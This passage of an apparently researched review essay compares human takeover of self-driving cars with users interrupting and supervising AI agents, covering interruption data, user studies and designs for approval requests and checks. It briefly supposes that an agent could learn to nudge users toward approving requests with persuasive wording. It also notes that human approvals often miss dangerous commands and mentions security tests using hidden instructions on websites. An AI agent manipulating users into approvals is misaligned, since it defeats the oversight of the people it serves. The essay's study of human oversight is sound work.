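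5. **Users will step in faster with practice, but will not necessarily understand more.** Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about a second sooner the second time, and the participants whom Trafton and colleagues interrupted without warning also improved within an hour. Researchers could have the same people step in several times on different tasks, recording both how soon they act and how much they know about the agent's work. Confidence is fairly high for speed, since users will learn where to find the stop button and the trace. It is low for understanding. Each new task has a new history, and some users may become faster only because they have stopped reading, as Anthropic's testers may have done after fifty prompts.

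## What happens when users step in on agents

Researchers who study agent users have recorded how often people step in, when in the task they do so, and why. They have not timed people's responses to an alert or tested what people know when they act. The five predictions drawn from driving are therefore largely untested, though some of this evidence bears on them indirectly.

### Reasons for stepping in

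Guo and colleagues had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent that worked in their browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before carrying it out. Participants could let the agent go ahead, pause it or take over.

People stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or couldn't handle a page, for example because of a captcha. They also stepped in because of preferences they had not mentioned. Someone might ask for toothpaste and not realise that they care about the brand until the agent goes for the wrong one. This has little parallel in driving, because drivers rarely realise during a takeover that they want a different destination.

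Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people, but its data on interruptions come only from the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why users interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
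|---|---|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
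| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval for an action | 11% |

Users clearly wanted to continue the work themselves in only about one in seven interruptions. The true share may be higher, because the listed reasons cover only 68 per cent of interruptions. Still, takeover experiments probably resemble a minority of interruptions in programming, because every driver in them had to steer or brake by hand.

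Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most often, it stops to have the user choose between approaches. This requires more of the user than the hotel's payment page does, because a programmer has to understand what each approach would mean for the rest of the program. The prediction that many users will act before they understand what the agent has done therefore matters for a large share of stops, but Anthropic did not check whether people chose well.

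### Late takeovers and handbacks

On the standard tasks in Guo and colleagues' study, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the participant took 1.6. On the tasks that people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. There were 200 tasks of each kind, so the participants' steps add up to

200 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.9 = 500

Guo and colleagues report 1,476 human steps in total, which is more than these averages imply. For the agent, the averages imply 2,640 steps, close to the reported total of 2,748, so the averages are probably right. The human total may include something else, such as clicks on the pause button. Based on the averages, people carried out about one step in six.

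Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they did so, and whether they then returned control:

- Hands-off users almost never stepped in.
- Collaborative users stepped in fairly early, made a short correction and usually handed control back.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
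- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

Drivers in takeover experiments are most like the last group, since they have been out of the loop and then do everything by hand. But there is very little evidence on this group. The data Guo and colleagues used to model its behaviour contain only 11 steps at which someone intervened, out of 131.

The grouping also depends on the method. The algorithm divides people into as many groups as researchers request, and Guo and colleagues requested four for 20 people. They describe handback rates only as low, medium or high, and count a handback only if the agent takes at least one more action afterwards. A user who steps in at the final click leaves the agent nothing to do, so that user counts as keeping control even if they would have handed it back. This makes stepping in late and keeping control partly the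 same finding.

The records include the time of every action and a snapshot of the page, so they could help test the prediction that errors cluster in the first few actions after a user steps in. So far, Guo and colleagues have analysed when and why people stepped in, but not whether their actions were correct. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some attempts that went badly are probably missing.

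It is hard to predict when someone will step in. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict interventions from the page, the earlier steps and the action the agent was about to take. In a test on 251 steps, their best model identified about 8 of the 37 interventions, and half of its 16 warnings were false alarms. It classified 85.3 per cent of the steps correctly, the same share as a rule that always predicts no intervention. The researchers had only 1,247 steps to train on, and more data might help. But data from the screen cannot fully reveal a preference that the user has not yet noticed, which limits how well an agent can time its own requests.

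### Watching before acting

Guo and colleagues' participants saw each action before it happened, so the study provides little evidence about people who have looked away. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people who switched between watching an agent and doing other work. Twelve professional designers built web pages in Figma, a design program, while an agent worked on the same canvas. They could edit the canvas at any time, give the agent spoken instructions or stop it. The researchers later showed them recordings of their work and asked why they had acted as they did.

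The table shows what the designers did during the agent's 255 turns. Many turns included several of these activities, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What the designer did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent without stepping in | 70.2% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked alongside it, for example by editing or copying its output | 33.7% |
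| Gave it a new instruction | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

The designers left the agent alone in about 30 per cent of turns. In the rest, they always watched it before stepping in. This counts slightly against the prediction that many users will act before they understand. But drivers also look at the road before they steer, and many still make their first input before they know what is around them. Son and colleagues recorded that the designers watched, not what they knew. The designers could also see the agent's work on the canvas as it happened, whereas someone who returns to a half-finished hotel booking sees only the current page.

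Some designers saw a reason to step in but did not. Those who did not yet know what the agent could do often watched it finish to find out, and others felt that correcting it would be too much trouble. The drivers who hit the garbage bag also waited, but they did so because they expected the car to brake. Waiting was often sensible for the designers, because they could fix the page afterwards. Their behaviour supports the point that people who notice an error may not act on it. Son and colleagues did not vary how reliable the agent was, so their study does not test the prediction that trust makes people miss more errors.

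An earlier version of the agent could not distinguish the designers' edits from its own, so it sometimes misread or undid them. Ten designers tried this version, and those who had this problem avoided stepping in while the agent was working. The problem hardly arises in cars, because the automation usually switches off when the driver brakes, leaving the driver in control. The user of a shared canvas may have to compete with an agent that is still working.

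A low rate of stepping in may therefore mean that the agent is doing well, or that users have learned that stepping in makes things worse.

### Does experience make people better monitors?

Users with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this share rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from checking actions as the agent proposes them to letting it work and interrupting when something goes wrong.

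The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less flattering conclusion from the same data, that experienced users don't intervene "much more often". The interruption rate rose by four percentage points, which is also an increase of 80 per cent, so either description is defensible. But the rate alone cannot show whether people became better at noticing problems:

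interruptions per turn = problems per turn × share of problems noticed + interruptions for other reasons

Suppose users interrupt only when they notice a problem. If 10 per cent of turns contain a problem and new users notice half of these problems, they interrupt in 5 per cent of turns. Experienced users could reach 9 per cent by noticing nine in ten of the same problems, or by still noticing only half if their tasks are harder and 18 per cent of turns contain a problem. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the rise, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

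The way Anthropic counts interruptions allows other explanations for why experienced users interrupt more. New users can reject a command at the permission prompt instead of interrupting the agent, so part of the rise may come from experienced users raising the same objections by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent longer stretches of work. If their turns last 1.8 times as long as new users' turns, they interrupt no more often per minute.

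The experienced group probably also contains different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted the agent more often from the start. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the same people's early and late sessions on tasks of similar difficulty.

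Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is a different measure, but it suggests that the agent's quality affects how often people step in, regardless of their experience.

The rising interruption rate is reasonable evidence that many experienced users still monitor the agent to some extent after they stop approving each action. We can infer little from it about whether they catch a larger share of problems, because nobody counted the problems they missed. Giving up approval prompts may not reduce their protection much, since most testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved a dangerous command. The data are only a loose test of the prediction that practice makes users step in faster, because they measure how often people interrupted, not how quickly.

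Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) accounts better for differences between tasks. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and compares those with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and with users from the same broad occupational group. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a program must follow.

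The most relevant sessions are those that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. The table shows how they ended. Verified success means Claude judged that the user succeeded and found firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome of sessions that hit trouble | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

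Users with intermediate knowledge achieved at least partial success about as often as experts did, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most of the benefit. This fits the expectation that practice with an agent will not necessarily improve understanding, because users can learn how to stop an agent without learning the subject matter, such as accounting rules.

The study may overstate this gap, however, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user, so a user who successfully steered the agent out of trouble would look more like an expert. The study also measured how sessions ended rather than what happened when someone interrupted, so it cannot show why experienced users interrupt more.

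### Keeping up while the agent runs

The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so the programmers rarely waited long, but people can lose track even in that time. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven switched to other work while an agent was running, and seven used their phones or social media. One reported missing the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it.

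In Pu and colleagues' later trial, six of the 16 people described having to break off a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. Pu and colleagues contrast this with the usual account of interruptions, in which a person leaves one task, does another and then returns. An agent's user has to monitor both tasks. Studies of interrupted work may therefore underestimate the effort of doing something else while an agent runs, although someone who checks back often should also have less to catch up on.

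The trial tested whether a panel beside the agent's chat could keep people informed. While the agent worked, the panel listed decisions the agent had made without being told to, suggested other directions for the task and answered questions about the work so far. Each participant did one web or video task with the panel and another without it. Researchers recorded 119 waits and then asked the participants to rate their experience from 1 to 7.

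| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People stayed more engaged with the task but found it more demanding. They welcomed the extra effort of thinking about the task itself, but they also had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Some felt overwhelmed when new suggestions arrived before they had finished with the last ones. Students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment had a similar problem when they and a computer generated options together. A panel can inform users and still take up attention they need to use the information.

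Pu and colleagues tested the panel as a whole, so it is unclear whether the list of decisions or the suggestions caused most of the effect. Only the list tells users what the agent has done, so a version without the suggestions might keep them informed with fewer drawbacks.

Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them said that without the panel, they did not understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. This modestly supports the prediction that users will miss visible errors, because in the web-building tasks the agent's reasoning and code were on the screen in both conditions. But Pu and colleagues did not plant errors, so they could not compare how many errors participants caught with and without the panel.

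The trial is weaker evidence on understanding, because nobody tested what participants knew. People who feel involved may still be wrong about the agent's work, just as people who felt confident about the traffic in Lu and colleagues' clips did not remember it significantly better. Time in the agent's tab also doesn't measure how long participants followed the agent. Many said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so they relied on its account of what the agent was doing. Participants used the panel for only about 15 minutes, and five said its novelty was a reason for their interest.

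### The missing takeover time

Neither Anthropic nor Guo, Pu, Son and their colleagues measured how long users took from an alert to their first correct action, which is the central quantity in driving research. They also did not compare how well people stepped in after watching an agent and after doing something else. These studies therefore leave untested the prediction that a few users will take many times longer than the typical user, although it would be one of the easiest to check.

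The closest figure to a takeover time comes from Guo and colleagues. On the standard tasks, people spent an average of 23.9 seconds on their 1.6 steps, or about 15 seconds a step, slightly slower than the agent's 13 or so. But this is not a takeover time, because it averages over all the steps people took and isn't measured from an alert. A user who spent 25 seconds working out what had happened and then clicked twice in five seconds would have the same average as one who spent 15 seconds on each of two clicks.

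How much a slow response costs depends partly on how often agents do things that users cannot undo. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer (Anthropic had Claude classify them). At that rate, the chance that an agent takes at least one irreversible step in ten minutes, or about 46 steps, is

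1 − 0.992^46 = 0.31

This is about half the 60 per cent obtained by assuming one irreversible step in 50. The risk varies greatly with the task. Almost half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually reverse an edit. An agent that books travel or answers customers will probably take irreversible steps more often.

An experiment could measure the missing time. Researchers would give everyone the same task and randomly assign half to watch the agent and half to do other work. After several minutes, the agent would stop and alert the user, having already made a mistake that the user had to correct, such as reserving the wrong hotel. The researchers would record when each person first acted and when they first did something that helped correct the mistake. A long gap between the two, filled with wrong clicks, would support the prediction that people act before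 they understand. A third group could do the early steps by hand and inherit the same mistake.

Such an experiment would need more people than a similar one with drivers, because agent users' response times probably vary more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one group takes twice as long as another, researchers need roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 2)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response times. For the younger drivers in Li and colleagues' experiment, σ was about 0.47, so eight people per group would be enough. The times that Iqbal and Horvitz's office workers took to resume a task after an email imply a σ of about 1.15, which would require 43 per group. None of the experiments by Guo, Pu or Son and their colleagues had that many people in total.

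Companies could measure part of this without an experiment. Anthropic already records when Claude Code stops, and could probably calculate how long users take to answer its questions. These times would show how slow the slowest users are in their own work, but not whether they spent the time reading what the agent had done or doing something else, or whether their replies were right.

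## How to design the request and the handover

Designers can choose how early a car or an agent asks for help, what the request contains, what happens if nobody answers, and how often the person has to respond. Driving researchers have tested several of these choices in simulators. Many of the designs for agents are prototypes or proposals that nobody has compared with an alternative.

### How early to ask

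Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the time budget afresh for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is extra time that the car adds to let the driver carry out the manoeuvre and to allow for a wrong prediction.

Liang and colleagues based their inverted U, in which outcomes improve with a longer time budget and then get worse, on a reading of 100 papers. They did not fit the curve to data, so an engineer cannot use it to locate the peak. The outcomes it shows combine safety with drivers' comfort and satisfaction. They expect safety to stay high when the budget is too long, and attribute the decline mainly to inefficient takeovers that annoy drivers. However, in a study they cite, by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

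Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer in ten experiments by subtracting the typical takeover time from the budget each one recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. This average buffer depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested. Of the 11 studies in the overview, eight recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. A study that finds 7 seconds better than 4 cannot show whether 10 would be better still.

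Liang and colleagues also conclude that longer takeover times call for longer buffers, which is plausible, but the ten experiments hardly show it. The correlation between takeover time and buffer length is about 0.2, and it disappears without the one study that recommended 15 seconds.

An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), which the review also describes, is more useful because it varied the buffer directly. It tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a limit the researchers had set in advance.

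In the roadworks example, the average driver has a comfortable 5.7 of the nine seconds left to act, but one who takes more than five seconds to respond has less than four. About 18 per cent of the younger drivers reading from a tablet would take that long, according to the log-normal estimate. The budget would have to be 11 seconds to leave at least four for everyone except the slowest 5 per cent, who take more than seven to respond. The car would then have to recognise the roadworks 183 metres ahead at 60 km/h, or 367 metres ahead at 120 km/h. Drivers would probably need a little less time in a more urgent situation.

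A car could reserve the longest time budgets for slow drivers if it could identify them. AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an attempt to predict how well 32 people playing Tetris in a simulator would take over. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was the best predictor, followed by heart rate. The best model used data from the 11 seconds before the request. But such signals are sensitive to noise and often require a wearable sensor, and Liang and colleagues consider sensors in the steering wheel and pedals better established. Even a perfect prediction would not give a slow driver more time if the car had only just detected the obstacle.

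An agent can usually wait for its answer, so a long buffer does little harm unless the agent has already done something that will expire, such as reserving a room that the hotel will hold for 15 minutes. If users return as slowly as the office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study resumed a task after an email, about one request in twenty would go unanswered for almost an hour. This figure is only a rough guide, because those workers were returning to their own tasks, but it suggests the agent should ask the user about price and cancellation rules before it reserves anything.

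*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Before it acts, it shows the user a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept. Twelve people tried it for an hour each. Most edited the plan, usually to add personal preferences. But most also wanted to change something while the agent was running, so asking before the agent starts does not replace asking later. Because everyone in the study saw a plan, the study cannot show how many interruptions the plan prevented.

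### How to ask

When a takeover is predictable, the car can request it in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared staged requests with single signals at motorway exits, using 32 people in a simulator. The staged requests gave information, then a warning, then a command, through speech, moving images or both. With them, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, were better prepared, trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. Drivers who waited for the command before responding benefited most.

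This is encouraging for planned takeovers, but some of the benefit may come from the extra notice that a staged request can give drivers. An experiment can show that the stages themselves help only if both groups get the same total notice. Stages are also of little use when the lane is closed 150 metres ahead, because nine seconds is too short for a gradual build-up.

Sound and vibration shorten takeover time, but they don't show the driver where to look. The second experiment in the AAA Foundation report tested a red box around the side mirror as a cue for where to look. The box appeared for four seconds when another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot during a takeover. Each of the 12 participants experienced a flashing box, a steady box and no box. Drivers were less likely to collide with the other vehicle when the box flashed.

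A cue like this could help with the van behind the driver in the roadworks example, since many drivers brake or steer before checking a mirror, but twelve people are too few to show how large the benefit is. The cue works only for vehicles the car detects. If the sensors miss the van, a driver who has learned to rely on the box may take an unlit mirror to mean the lane is free.

The car can also remove the distraction. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to switch off whatever the driver is viewing on its built-in displays as soon as it issues a takeover request, according to a copy of the text on MarkLines, a car-industry site. The rule doesn't affect handheld phones, which delay takeovers by about a second more than mounted screens do.

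An agent's request has to do more than attract attention, because the user cannot see the history of the task by looking up. The evidence on what users fail to grasp suggests that it should cover four things:

- **What the agent has done.** For the hotel, the request might begin: "I have bought the train ticket and filled in the form for two nights from 4 July."
- **What is still pending.** "I have not reserved or paid for the room."
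- **What the user cannot undo.** "If you pay, you cannot get the €180 back."
- **What decision the agent needs.** "Should I pay for this room, look for a refundable one, or do something else?"

The software should fill in the first item from the page, not from the agent's account of its own actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's account and the page. In one case, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user who read only the list would approve the wrong dates. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) call for the same safeguard in *Calm Agent*, a proposal for agents that run in the background, and add that the interface should show when the agent cannot establish the current state.

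The last item needs to offer more than yes or no. Four of the 12 participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study asked for a third option on approval requests, so that they could change the action instead of accepting or rejecting it. Two preferred to answer several questions at once. Three found the system's reasoning too wordy, which is a reason to keep the four items short and link to the full trace.

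A fixed format may also protect users from persuasive wording. Feng and colleagues warn that agents might subtly nudge people towards approval. An agent trained on users' responses could learn that they approve cheerful requests and describe a non-refundable room as a great deal. This would be harder if a separate program filled in the price and the cancellation rule.

No one has tested whether a request with these four items leads to better decisions. Pu and colleagues put a panel beside an agent's chat that listed the agent's decisions. It kept people involved but made the work more demanding. An experimenter could plant a wrong date in a half-finished booking, give half the users the four items and the other half only a message that the agent needs their help, and count how many in each group pay for the booking with the wrong date.

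### What to do if nobody answers

Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must be able to come to a stop, known as the minimum-risk manoeuvre, if the driver does not respond appropriately to a takeover request. The driver can override the system at any time. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on the minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

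The version of the regulation quoted in Eriksson's slides requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts the manoeuvre. Countries have amended the regulation several times since 2021, so the current wording may differ. A car that waits ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop, needs about 200 metres in all from 60 km/h and about 525 metres from 130 km/h. The car therefore has to make its request much earlier under the higher speed limit.

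The car in the roadworks example has only 150 metres and would hit the barrier before the ten seconds were up. How hard it has to brake depends on how long it waits for the driver:

| Car starts braking after | Braking needed to stop at the barrier |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.9 m/s² |
| 5 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 7 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 8 s | 8.3 m/s² |

If the car waits eight seconds before braking, it needs nearly all the grip that tyres have on a dry road. If it starts braking gently when it makes the request, it takes 18 seconds to reach the barrier instead of nine, and by then it has stopped. The car can thus ask for help and prepare to do without it at the same time, and braking early gives the driver longer to respond. But the traffic behind has to slow down even when the driver would have responded after three seconds.

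A stop is also not always safe, particularly at night in the fast lane of a motorway. Regulators are still working on this problem. UN Regulation 185, a new and broader set of rules for automated driving systems, includes requirements for what a car does when it can no longer continue. Negotiators amended these requirements in the final version of June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers will have to monitor their systems on the road and report on them (UN News, 2026). If those reports include unanswered takeover requests, they could show how often drivers fail to respond outside a simulator.

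For an agent, stopping is usually the safest response to silence, but it has three options.

It can **pause** the whole task. This prevents further errors but may leave the task in a bad state. If the agent has cancelled one hotel and not yet booked another, the man has no room until he answers. An agent should therefore ask before it starts such a pair of steps.

The agent can **wait** for the answer and meanwhile do other parts of the task. Jin and colleagues favour this. In their design, the task continues within the limits the user has set, and a question that can wait stays attached to the task until the user returns. While the payment is pending, the agent could look up the route from the station to the conference. This works only if the other parts do not depend on the missing answer. If the agent reserves dinner near the first hotel and the man then chooses a hotel elsewhere, the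 reservation is wasted.

Or it can **continue** by making the decision itself. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the man would accept a non-refundable room for €200, and that the price will rise by €15 overnight. Booking now has an expected loss of 0.1 × €200 = €20, which is more than the €15 increase, so it is better to wait. If he could cancel free of charge, booking would be better. But the calculation assumes the agent's confidence is accurate, and it ignores whether the man gave the agent permission to spend his money. A sensible limit is that silence never counts as approval for a step the user cannot undo.

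Magentic-UI applies a rule of this kind. Its developers marked every type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The system always asks the user before uploading a file, for example, and never before scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the user must approve. Neither this system's evaluation nor any driving study shows which of the three options works best when users stay away for an hour.

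### How often to ask

If an agent asks for a check only at the end, an early error can spoil everything that follows, but if it asks after every step, users may as well do the task themselves. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

It is based on how their eight participants dealt with errors. They checked the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model makes four assumptions:

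- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user does not know the task well and so has to review the steps in order.
- An error spoils the steps after it.
- If the result at one check is right, all the earlier steps were right too.

Suppose the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from then on is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + R + W(m, j) + T\*(m − 1)]

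The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time the check takes, D(m) the time to find the error, R the time to explain the correction, and W(m, j) the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. T\* is the expected time from a given step onwards with the best schedule. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the next check that makes T smallest. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i).

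The benefit of an extra check depends strongly on the agent's reliability. Suppose a task has ten steps of about 13 seconds each. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 4.1 steps per task, starting from its first error. Adding a check halfway cuts the average to 2.6 steps and saves about 20 seconds. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the extra check saves only about three seconds. This simplified calculation leaves out the time spent finding errors and any new errors in the redone steps, but it shows why a schedule of checks that suits an unreliable agent would annoy the user of a reliable one.

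Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The agents made errors that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock.

| | Result with intermediate checks |
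|---|---|
| Average time per task | 229 s, against 265 s with a check only at the end (−13.5%) |
| When the error came early | about 29% less time |
| When it came in the middle | about 2% less time |
| When it came late | 4.5% more time |
| Time per check | 38% shorter |
| Preferred by | 39 of 48 participants |

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that early checks save time when something goes wrong early. The average saving of 36 seconds probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the comparison seems to cover only tasks with a planted error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues put into the model, about a third of tasks would contain no error, and in those tasks an extra check only adds time.

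The model also leaves out anything else the user might do while the agent works. Across both conditions, the agent's own work took up 78 per cent of the time, and much of the saving came from the agent having less to redo. A person who answers email in the meantime loses little when the agent takes 30 seconds longer, but a badly timed check that pulls them away from the email could easily lose them more than 36 seconds.

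Another weakness of the model is its assumption that users who check a wrong result always notice the error. Even in the small study that inspired the model, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and those who saw it after many prompts stopped it less often. If each extra check makes people less careful, the best schedule has fewer checks than the one the model produces.

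Careless approvals could also distort the schedule of requests over time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system update its estimate of the agent's reliability from experience, so that it asks less often as successes accumulate. If it counts each careless approval as a success, its estimate will rise even when the agent is making mistakes, and the user will get even fewer chances to notice them.

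The model counts only time, so a mistaken step that takes 30 seconds to redo is treated the same whether it puts the wrong soap in a cart or sends an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Magentic-UI's users mostly wanted the same distinction. Several endorsed approval for payments, but half of the 12 found it unnecessary for adding an item to a cart. Feng and colleagues note a similar drawback when an agent switches too readily to watch mode, where the user has to supervise directly.

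This evidence favours a few fixed checks before irreversible steps, and early checks on long tasks where the agent often fails. The hotel booking would need a question about preferences at the start and a second question before payment. A check after each page would add little, particularly because choosing a hotel violates the model's first assumption. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants could not say whether that was an error.

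### Taking control and giving it back

Braking usually switches the automation off, and the driver can switch it on again later. The car then senses the current road conditions, so the driver does not have to explain what happened in between. An AI agent, however, may have a plan that no longer fits what the user has done.

In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent at any time or start clicking in the agent's browser. The system hands over control at once and displays a message that the user is in charge and should tell the agent about any changes. The user gives control back by sending a message. This avoids the problem that designers had in Son and colleagues' study, where they struggled with an agent that undid their edits. But it relies on the user to report the edits. If the man changes the dates and resumes the task without mentioning it, the agent may book a restaurant for the old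 ones. It would be safer for the agent to compare the page before and after the takeover and list the differences for the user to confirm.

Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the system partly with simulated users, language models that answered when the agent asked for help. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches and work with files, the agent alone got 30.3 per cent right. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, the agent got 51.9 per cent right, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks.

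The gain looks large for so few interruptions. However, in 18 per cent of tasks the agent relied on the simulated user for the final answer, so much of the gain may not have come from help along the way. A simulated user also never loses track of the task, as a person might after 20 minutes away.

The 12 human participants came closer to that situation because each supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium tickets. Many said they would want to use such a system this way, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Four found it easy to understand where a task stood when they came back to it, and one of them credited the system's summaries, but two found it difficult. Four wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue from there, which would suit people who discover an error late.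 The study recorded opinions and behaviour but did not measure how quickly or correctly people stepped in. A separate set of 24 adversarial scenarios, such as websites with hidden instructions for the agent, tested security, not the handover.

Jin and colleagues try to make most takeovers unnecessary. Their prototype, Orvlet, works in a hidden browser and shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The user can read the task's status, open a card with a few controls, or type a new instruction. To pause music, for example, the user presses a button on the card while the agent continues the task, so the user doesn't have to hand control back afterwards. The system stores the goal, the user's constraints, the current state, the available actions and the history in a record that both the agent and the interface use.

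A returning user would therefore find most of what a good request should contain in one place. But Jin and colleagues demonstrate Orvlet only with music, clocks, share prices and a count of a software project's followers, and they report no user study. In these examples, a user who misreads the card loses a few seconds at most. A hotel booking would be a much harder test, because the card would have to make clear that pressing one of its buttons makes a non-refundable payment of €180.
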